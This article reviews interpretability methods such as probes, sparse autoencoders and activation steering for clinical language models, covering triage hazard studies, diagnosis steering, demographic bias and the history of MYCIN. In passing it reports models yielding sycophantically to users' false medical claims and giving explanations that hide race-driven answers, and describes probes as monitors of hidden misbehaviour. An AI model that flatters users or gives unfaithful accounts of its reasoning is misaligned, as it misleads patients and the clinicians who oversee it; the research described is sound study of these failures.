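# Bringing AI interpretability research into clinical practice: the role of clinicians, workflow designers and regulators

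## What does interpretability research produce, and why might it need people from medicine?

Interpretability is research into how an artificial intelligence (AI) model arrives at its outputs. This research is needed because engineers choose a modern model's design and training procedure, but the training sets its millions or billions of numerical values. Researchers then have to find out what those values do together, much as a physiologist studies an organ. Hospitals have begun to use such models to support diagnosis and plan treatment. They have a narrower concern than researchers, which is whether the model is safe for a given patient and task, and who steps in when it is not.

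Some people with experience in both fields believe that interpretability research will not meet that concern without domain collaborators. These are people who take part in AI research and have working knowledge of clinical care, patient safety, workflow design or medical regulation.

### One message, four tools

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant built on a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A patient writes that she started new blood pressure tablets last week and her lips look a bit swollen this morning, and she asks whether to take today's dose. The assistant files the message as routine. A nurse should call her at once, because some common blood pressure drugs can cause a swelling that spreads to the tongue and throat and blocks the airway.

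*Feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The method LIME makes many copies of the message with words deleted, records the assistant's urgency score for each copy, and fits a simple sum to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is that word's contribution. SHAP, a related method, averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Both methods give the researcher a number for every word in the message. "Swollen" might have pushed the output slightly towards urgent, and "tablets" and "dose" more strongly towards routine. These numbers are useful for a first look, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of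 the same output.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. To train one, a researcher collects the activations for several hundred messages that clinicians have already labelled. The classifier often has the form p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are values the classifier learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the message about swollen lips, the probe might return 0.93, meaning that the activations resemble those of urgent messages even though the assistant answered "routine". A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

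Researchers usually report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe can have a very high AUROC even when the model's own answers are poor. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on patient cases, in a model whose answers missed more than half of the hazards. A clinic also has to choose a cut-off score above which a message counts as urgent. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects at that cut-off, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If 20 of 1,000 messages are urgent, a test with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% catches 15 of them and misses 5. It also sends the nurse 98 routine messages, so only 15 of her 113 alerts are for urgent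 messages.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels to begin with. It is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once, that people can try to name. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, set out the usual training objective for a medical readership. The SAE turns the activations x into a code c, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that code, and training minimises

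‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises having many active features, and α sets the balance between them. Given the patient's message, an SAE might return a handful of active features. A person then names each one, perhaps "recently started a medicine" or "swelling of the face", by reading other texts that activate it. This naming is the first step that draws on medical knowledge. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin"; one physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. They regard SAEs as tools for auditing a model after the fact, and they state that a tidy set of features does not establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

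*Steering* changes a model's internal activations while it runs to change its output. In the simplest version, the researcher adds a vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α is now the strength of the push. The vector might be the average difference in activations between urgent messages that the assistant caught and urgent messages that it missed. If this works, the assistant labels a missed message "urgent". But the push also acts on every other message while it is switched on, including some that the assistant had sorted correctly. Barez and colleagues add that an intervention that works in one model may not transfer to another.

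### Explaining an output and studying a mechanism

Feature attribution belongs to *explainable AI* (XAI), a set of methods that give users reasons for a model's output, often without examining the model's internals. Probes, SAEs and steering belong to *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies a model's internal representations and computations. The boundary is not sharp. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. That definition would exclude a probe used without a follow-up intervention, yet they also count probes among the field's most widely used tools.

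*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the philosophers Kästner and Crook, illustrates why the difference matters. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. An attribution method can highlight the label, but it cannot explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the apple. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect the error. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made the failure easy to explain and to predict in new images. Kästner and Crook accept that XAI has uses, since LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, but they argue that explanations of single cases, however many, do not add up to an account of how the system works as a whole. In a clinic, knowing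 that "tablets" weighed heavily in one message does not settle whether the assistant will also miss a swollen tongue in a patient who has just started an antibiotic.

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic research can supply such an account for today's largest models. Google DeepMind's team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models in full to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting activations to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Researchers continue to develop new tools, including the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey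 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the start-up Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models directly, without using an SAE. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Barez and colleagues wrote in November that the field's usefulness for safety is still open to debate, and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

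### What a hospital can act on

The four tools have produced a column of word scores, a probability of 0.93, a short list of named features and a changed answer. The nurse who runs the message queue can do very little with any of them. She first needs a known failure described in terms of patients: the assistant tends to file swelling after a new medicine as routine, particularly when the patient plays it down. That description must then reach someone who can act on it, such as an engineer at the supplier who can retrain the model or a manager who can send every message about a new medicine straight to a nurse. Somebody also has to produce evidence that acting helps, meaning that the clinic misses fewer urgent messages and the nurses can still get through the queue.

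In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, towards some goal outside interpretability itself. They grade work by how exactly it specifies the action (concreteness) and how well it shows that the action is worth taking (validation), and they ask researchers to say who should act. Applied to a hospital, these criteria would make a finding actionable when it identifies a failure that matters to patients, reaches someone with the authority and means to respond, and comes with evidence that the response helps.

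Much current work falls short of even the general version. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, held at a leading machine learning conference, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, because a new method can be published without any demonstrated use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. They also cite benchmarks in which plain prompting or further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Likewise, if a rule that forwards any message containing "swollen" and "lips" catches the same patients as a probe, a clinic should use the rule.

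Access is another obstacle, because most of these methods need a model's weights and activations, which a hospital that rents a proprietary model usually can't see. The person who could run a probe may well work for a different organisation from the person who knows about the swollen lips.

### Who the domain collaborators are

"People from medicine" covers several occupations, and they know different things.

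- A *clinician* knows which errors are dangerous. To most engineers a slightly swollen lip is a minor complaint, and to a nurse or doctor who has seen an airway close it is an emergency. Clinicians also supply the labels on which probes depend and the names that people give to SAE features.
- A *workflow or human-factors designer* knows how the work runs on an ordinary day: who reads the urgent queue, what happens to it after five o'clock, how many false alarms a nurse will put up with before she stops looking.
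- A *clinical safety officer* answers for the safety of a health IT system and keeps its hazard log, a record of the ways the system could harm patients, with causes, controls and remaining risk. This is the person who would have to fit a finding about activations into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
- A *regulatory specialist*, usually on the manufacturer's staff, knows what the company has claimed the product is for, what evidence those claims require, and which changes to the model would mean going back to the authorities.
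- A *regulator* works for the authority that sets those requirements and judges the evidence. A regulator can explain what would count as adequate proof, but is in an awkward position as a research partner, having perhaps to rule later on the product that comes out of the research.

One person can hold two of these roles, but a clinician does not necessarily know how to do the other four. A cardiologist, for example, may not know how a hazard log works.

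This section examines the claim that interpretability research needs people from medicine, and that its findings will not make care safer without them. Orgad and colleagues lend some support to a milder claim by suggesting that clinicians' complaints about unreliable explanations may reveal failure modes to engineers. Clinicians who want to be hired for this work have an interest in the stronger claim, so it needs checking, but their interest doesn't make it false. It could be wrong in at least two ways. Researchers might get what they need from published guidelines and a well-labelled dataset, without working with a clinician. Or the methods themselves might be what limits progress, in which case a team of nurses and safety officers would get no further than a team of engineers. Evidence for the claim would have to show that collaborators from medicine changed what a team found, or what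 a hospital then did, in a way that helped patients.

### The same demand in the 1970s

Physicians were asking computers to explain their advice long before neural networks reached the clinic. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, gave advice on infections and antibiotics. It was an *expert system*, meaning that it reasoned from rules people had written with specialists' help. Its explanations began as a debugging command that printed the current rule in programming code. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, describes how the team then had the rules printed in English and added the commands WHY and HOW, which let a user follow the chain of reasoning up or down. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a program for acute kidney failure, encouraged the team. Gorry wanted explanations in terms a physician could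 understand, so that an expert could spot a wrong step and correct it.

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, later asked 146 physicians to rate the abilities a computer consultant should have, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its advice rated highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. However, the sample was skewed towards physicians interested in computing. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a list of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. They were also rating hypothetical abilities rather than a program they were using in practice.

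MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but nobody ever used it routinely to treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter from the project, gives mostly mundane reasons. Doctors were content with the way they already chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour.

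For its successor, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, the group worked differently from the start. A team of 29 computer scientists, clinicians, statisticians and support staff first studied how information moved through the cancer clinic. An engineer with experience in human factors advised on the design, including a number pad laid out like a push-button telephone. The programmers showed mock-ups and revised them until everyone was satisfied. The finished program replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and it took them 5 to 7 minutes to use. The Stanford clinic began limited use of it in May 1981.

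This is very early evidence for working with domain collaborators, but the collaborators do not deserve all the credit. The group had deliberately picked a field that already had written treatment protocols, and it could learn from MYCIN's mistakes. MYCIN's builders also had an advantage that today's researchers lack. When a doctor typed WHY, the program could print the rule it was applying, because a person had written that rule.

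## Can knowledge of a model's internals correct or catch clinical errors?

Unlike MYCIN, a language model contains no written rule that its builders could find and correct. Researchers who see signs of an error in its activations can try to correct the answer while the model runs, or flag the case for a person to check. They can also study the activations before release to learn which patients the model is likely to fail. Experiments on medical language models so far give the most support to this study before release, and modest support to flagging. Attempts to correct answers have mostly failed, apart from a few successes on narrow tasks.

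### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues ran the most direct test, on 400 short patient cases. The lead author, a physician, wrote 200 of them, most containing a hazard such as anaphylaxis, a drug interaction or an overdose in a child. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus, classifying 144 cases as hazardous and 256 as benign.

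Two fairly small models then triaged each case in free text. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, caught 51 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 35%. Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, caught 65, or 45%. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations distinguished hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this mismatch the *knowledge-action gap*, and they tried to close it in four ways.

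- *Concept steering.* Steerling-8B routes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, whose values a researcher can overwrite. For each case the team overwrote the 20 concepts that best distinguished caught from missed hazards of that kind.
- *SAE steering.* The team trained an SAE on Qwen's middle layer, found 3,695 features that went with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at the level typical of hazards Qwen had caught.
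- *Activation patching.* The team found the layer where caught and missed hazards differed most, and added the average difference between them to the activations there.
- *Probe-guided steering.* The team made a similar push at the layer where the probe had worked best.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling-8B, physician-written cases only) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
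| SAE steering (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen), strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching (Qwen), strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Probe-guided steering (Qwen), strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Probe-guided steering (Qwen), strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering did more harm than good. The result in the table came from switching off the hazard concepts, which should have made the model less likely to detect hazards. Switching off random concepts did about as well, correcting 26 missed hazards and losing 29 correct detections. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. The concept layer was almost inactive, with 99.92% of its values below 0.01, so the model probably carries most of its information outside that layer.

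The researchers attribute the failure of SAE steering to the transformer's structure. Each layer adds to a running total that later layers also read and change, so later layers can make up for an edit at one point. To explain the activation patching results, they cite findings from the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into the words the model favours at that stage. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top. Even for hazards that Qwen caught, their average rank at the last layer was 13,380 out of about 152,000. The researchers infer that the model spreads information about danger over many directions and that a single push captures only some of them. They give much the same reason for the limits of probe-guided steering.

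The two methods with a net gain are the same method applied at neighbouring layers (22 and 23). Both add the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards to the activations of the last word or word fragment. Three limitations also weaken the best result, a net gain of 15 hazards. The team computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at that strength, although at half the strength a random direction lost more detections than it gained. They also do not report how steering affected the benign cases. If steering simply makes Qwen recommend urgent care more often, it would correct some misses but also send more well patients to the emergency department.

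The SAE was a poor one. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 tokens (words or fragments of words), fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, whereas published SAEs for newer Qwen models allow 100. The team acknowledges that a better SAE might isolate hazards more cleanly, so their result of zero is weak evidence about SAE steering in general.

### How large is the gap?

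Basu and colleagues calculate a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). But the difference is not a meaningful quantity, because sensitivity depends on a cut-off and AUROC does not.

The appendix allows a fairer comparison. At its best layer the probe classified 96.25% of cases correctly, so it made 15 errors in 400. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 129 out of 144, or 90%. Qwen's own answers were wrong in 119 cases. The probe did much better on this dataset, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers scored Qwen.

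Basu and colleagues used a program that searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor". But Qwen was addressing a care coordinator, and models often gave their advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program could miss. A refined program raises Qwen's measured sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, or 105 of the 144 hazards. By that count, Qwen had already caught at least 40 of the 79 hazards the team was trying to correct. Basu and colleagues reply that the original program scored steered and unsteered answers the same way, so it should not bias the comparison. But some of the "corrections" may have been changes of wording, from advice about the patient to advice addressed to "you".

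The probe may also have had help from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no valid clinical connection with it. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were physician-written. Of the 256 benign cases, 188 were real messages. A classifier could therefore ignore the medicine, recognise a physician's prose, and call every such case a hazard. For a rule with only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

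sensitivity = 132/144 ≈ 0.917

specificity = 188/256 ≈ 0.734

AUROC = (0.917 + 0.734)/2 ≈ 0.83

This rule would make 80 errors to the probe's 15, so the source of a case cannot account for the whole result. Separate figures for the two halves of the dataset would show how much it does account for, but the appendix gives only pooled ones. They still set some limits. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 680 of those pairs wrongly. Suppose that all 680 lay within the physician-written cases, which make up 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. The AUROC there would still be 0.92. If they all lay within the real messages, which make up only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, it would be 0.70. (This assumes that the team computed AUROC over all 400 cases together.)

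So the probe did separate hazards from benign cases among the vignettes, where a case's source doesn't reveal whether it is hazardous. It is unclear how well the probe did on real messages, which are what a clinic receives, because its 15 errors could include missing all 12 hazards in those messages.

In the appendix, the probe already reached 0.964 at Qwen's earliest layer, where the model has barely begun to process the message, so much of what it picked up may be vocabulary. A simple classifier trained on the words alone, with the same physicians' labels, might have done nearly as well, but the team reports no such comparison. Qwen did miss hazards that a trained classifier could find, but this doesn't show that Qwen had identified the danger internally and left it out of its response.

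*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar signal in three other models, tested on 60 triage vignettes. A probe on the activations from the patient's description identified which cases needed emergency care with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a multiple-choice answer. There, the AUROC was about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, about 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B, and at chance in Qwen3-8B. Information that a probe can read from the patient's description may therefore have faded by the time the model answers.

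The same experiments suggest that scoring against an answer key can count appropriate advice as an error. Gemma 3 4B got 55% of cases right with multiple-choice answers and 72% in free text, while the two larger models did somewhat worse in free text. Some free-text answers gave conditional advice that matched no option in the answer key, such as going to the emergency department only above a certain blood pressure. A clinician on the team reviewed four such answers from Gemma 3 12B and judged three appropriate.

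### Steering towards a known diagnosis

A more hopeful result comes from Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, who report gains from steering in eleven open models. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a diagnosis code from a professional medical coder. They grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters of ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases, and computed a direction for each chapter:

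v = W(z̄₁ − z̄₀)

Here z̄₁ is the average of the SAE's features over notes in the chapter, z̄₀ is the average over all other notes, and W is the part of the SAE that turns features back into activations. The researchers call the result a *clinical concept center*. In every model, single SAE features separated one chapter's notes from the rest fairly well, with a best average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.92.

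In the steering test, each model read a summary and had to choose the letter of the matching chapter, while the researchers added that chapter's direction to the model's activations. The probability of the correct letter rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models it rose by at most 2 points, and the confidence interval included zero for two of them. The researchers then had three models write free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes. Steering added 1.1 to 2.3 correct chapters per hundred notes, and one of the three gains was not statistically significant on its own.

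These gains depend on knowing the answer, because the researchers always steered towards the true chapter. They argue that a hospital would have a good idea of the chapter in advance, since it knows which department is using the model. But a patient on a heart ward can have pneumonia, and steering towards a wrong chapter made the written diagnoses worse. The task was also easier than diagnosis, because the summaries included the section that states the discharge diagnosis. In the multiple-choice task, telling the model that it was a specialist in the relevant field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points, more than steering did.

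The list of answer options also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, it gives 460–519 for diseases of the circulatory system, but those are the ICD-9 codes for respiratory disease. If the scoring followed the code ranges, a model that recognised a heart attack and chose "circulatory" would have lost the point. A medical coder would probably have spotted the errors quickly.

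The two teams' results are consistent. Both easily read clinical information from the activations, and both found that steering improved few answers. Basu and colleagues' best setting produced a net gain of 15 out of 144 hazards, about 10 per hundred, which is more than the gain in written diagnoses that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Basu and colleagues were more pessimistic because they wanted steering to repair most errors in a safety-critical task, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues wanted to know whether steering towards the right concept changes the model's output at all. They found that it does slightly.

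Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that a null result can come from too small a steering dose. A dose that steered one of their Qwen models changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in a Gemma model, while a random direction changed 12. The dose was tiny compared with the Gemma model's own activations, and a larger one had an effect. The SAE test on Qwen 2.5, in which no answer changed under any condition, could have failed for the same reason.

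### Where correction has worked

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long stretch of reasoning. Liu tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 medical exam questions. None reliably improved accuracy, and one version lowered it by 12.1 percentage points. Weak steering cannot explain these results, because steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely.

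Liu suggests that the problem is overlap between the direction that marked these errors and a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones. About 88% of the first direction coincided with the second, so a push along it may disturb computation that the model needs. Steering can control whether a model refuses a request, and the direction for refusal had almost no such overlap. Liu offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and it rests on a comparison of only two directions. A small trained network, which can adapt its push to each case, did gain 2.8 points by correcting 140 wrong answers while making 104 right answers wrong.

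If the hypothesis is right, steering should do better at changing how a model responds to people than at improving its clinical judgement. One recent success fits that pattern. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, worked on models that give way when a user insists on something false. In their example, the record gives a blood result as 4.2 mmol/L and the user claims it is 6.2. The unsteered model agrees and recommends calcium gluconate, which the patient does not need. Their method adds two pushes, each with its own detector:

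h′ = h + a₁g₁d₁ + a₂g₂d₂

The push d₁ discourages unsupported claims, and d₂ discourages giving way. Each detector g returns a value from 0 to 1, and a sets the strength, so the pushes barely change the activations on an ordinary question. In 600 conversations with mounting pressure, a 4-billion-parameter model gave way in 570 without steering, and with steering it held out longer in 551 of those. It may still have given way later in these conversations, and another language model did the scoring.

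Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, get the best correction results on clinical notes. Their method, which does not edit the activations, decides whether a discharge summary supports a diagnosis such as diabetes. It uses the logit lens to track the model's preference between "yes" and "no" from an early layer to the last. If the preference grows, the method nudges the final answer towards it. If an early "yes" fails to grow, the method nudges the answer towards "no". If the early and late layers disagree, it does nothing.

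Across 16 diseases, this method fixed 17.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and broke 1.3% of its correct answers. Most answers were correct to begin with, so this amounts to roughly 390 answers fixed and 190 broken. Nearly all the broken answers were correct "no" answers, so the new errors are mainly diagnoses of diseases the patients do not have. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what happens after the diagnosis, which the benchmark does not cover. The method also needs a question with a fixed set of answers, so it could not rewrite a free-text reply to a patient. Sakib and colleagues recommend further validation before any clinical use.

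### Flagging doubtful answers

A flag doesn't change the model's answer, so it cannot make a correct answer wrong. A probe can also be used for flagging even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, as long as the probe's score rises when the answer is likely to be wrong or the patient is in danger.

Liu tested whether the same kind of signal that had failed to correct errors could catch them. A probe that read the activations after each answer predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.610, which is not much better than chance but higher than all five standard uncertainty measures in the comparison, the best of which reached 0.569. When the model withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%, but in a hospital a person would have to handle the withheld questions.

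Simpler methods did as well as the probe or better. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, although the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer gave 72.7% accuracy without withholding any answers. This takes ten times as much computing, which may still cost little compared with a clinician's time. Liu does not consider the probe sufficient on its own as a clinical safeguard.

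The hazard probe looks far more promising, and Basu and colleagues suggest using one as an independent monitor that sends cases to a person. An AUROC of 0.982 would be excellent if it held up in a clinic. But patients write every message there, so the probe would lose any help it got from recognising physicians' prose. Before relying on the probe, a hospital would need to know its sensitivity on many more than 12 real hazards and how many false alarms it would send to staff. It would also need to compare the probe with an ordinary classifier that reads the message without access to the model's activations.

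Activations might also help to choose between two answers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student to compare pairs of replies to 38 patient questions without knowing how the model had produced them. The raters preferred the reply with the stronger activation of the musculoskeletal concept 55.7% of the time, which could easily be chance. They preferred it 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs where the activations differed most. Two raters in one specialty are too few to justify a safeguard, but the team had fixed its predictions before the ratings came in.

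### Finding faults before release

Before a model is released, researchers have time to check suspected faults by ordinary testing. An interpretability method can therefore help them find faults even if it is wrong about some patients. Work on demographic bias provides the clearest examples.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for where a model represents a patient's gender and race. They found gender mostly in the middle layers. Changing the activations there could change patients' gender in generated case descriptions and shift the model's predictions of depression. The representation of race was more spread out and harder to change.

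Two of the same researchers then used SAEs to see what else a model associates with race. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) trained a probe to predict from discharge summaries whether a patient was Black or white, and looked at the SAE feature that contributed most. In two Gemma 2 models, this feature responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

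They next tested whether the association affects the models' answers. They strengthened the feature while the models assessed whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients rated at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the equivalent feature for white patients changed the share by at most 9 points. None of the models' written explanations for the steered answers mentioned race, so a reviewer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

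Testers can find some biases without examining a model's internals. Sakib and colleagues found a serious gender bias in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it the same notes with a different gender in the prompt. The model's answer on hypertension flipped in 53.5% of notes. Their correction reduced this to 38.0%, but it made flips more common for two of the 16 diseases. A swap test is easy to run and needs no access to activations, but the tester has to think of the swap first. Looking inside the model can suggest associations that nobody had planned to test, such as race with incarceration.

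However, an internal association does not prove that patients will be harmed. In Steerling-8B, Basu and colleagues found hundreds of concepts whose activation differed by the patient's race or ethnicity, yet triage accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Finding a bias also does not provide the means to remove it. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, switching off the feature for Black patients reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging risk from a patient's notes or deciding on pain relief, switching off the race features made almost no difference. The instruction worked better on these tasks and significantly reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests, but in the cocaine test it overshot,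 and the model became more likely to judge white patients to be at risk of cocaine abuse.

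## What do clinicians add when researchers examine a medical model?

Clinicians can help researchers recognise a model's dangerous shortcuts, name its internal features, and judge whether a finding matters for care. Some faults are obvious without medical training, and anyone can see that a model should not associate Black patients with incarceration, as the models that Ahsan and Wallace studied did. Other faults are harder to recognise because the pattern is real in the data and becomes dangerous only when a hospital acts on it. The best evidence for clinicians' help concerns these shortcuts. To name features, researchers can sometimes make do with labels that clinicians have already published. There is very little evidence so far about judging what matters for care.

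### Recognising a shortcut

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

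Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that you didn't need a medical background to question this rule. The team asked the project's doctors, who said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early, so they reach hospital sooner. Staff there regard them as high-risk and may send them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that rated them as low-risk might therefore lead a hospital to send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

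The computer scientists could see that the rule was odd, and the doctors explained why it was there. Their explanation mattered because it ruled out the obvious remedy of collecting more data. That would have removed the rule if it had been a fluke, but more data from the same hospitals would have shown the same effect of treatment.

The team could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The team went ahead with logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that they could change.

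Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a more flexible model that people can still read:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the patient's risk of death on a log-odds scale, and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one item, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of items. Because the terms add up, a person can look at each curve and delete or redraw one that is wrong. The model had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns too, but left this for further investigation.

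In this project, medical expertise was more useful for explaining the patterns a model had learned than for deciding in advance what shape those patterns should have. For the original logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten age bands. When Caruana and colleagues gave their newer model these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

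### An audit of skin-image classifiers

A neural network that analyzes photographs has no list of curves for a doctor to inspect. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents a way for dermatologists to examine five such networks. All five estimate whether a mark on the skin is likely to be malignant, and two are smartphone apps for the public.

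For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to redraw a photograph of a lesion in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They designed the training so that the second network would change only what affected the classifier's output. The resulting images are *counterfactuals*, which show how a photograph would have to differ to change that output. If the malignant version has darker pigment and more brown spots, the classifier probably relies on both.

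Two dermatologists then compared the versions independently, without knowing which one the classifier had labeled malignant. The researchers had shuffled pairs from all five classifiers together. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. The analysis used 192 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist would have needed roughly 24 hours for all 960.

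Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also consider it a sign of melanoma. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and pinkness. Darker surrounding skin made them more likely to predict "malignant", especially the one classifier trained only on light skin. The counterfactuals could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either could harm patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

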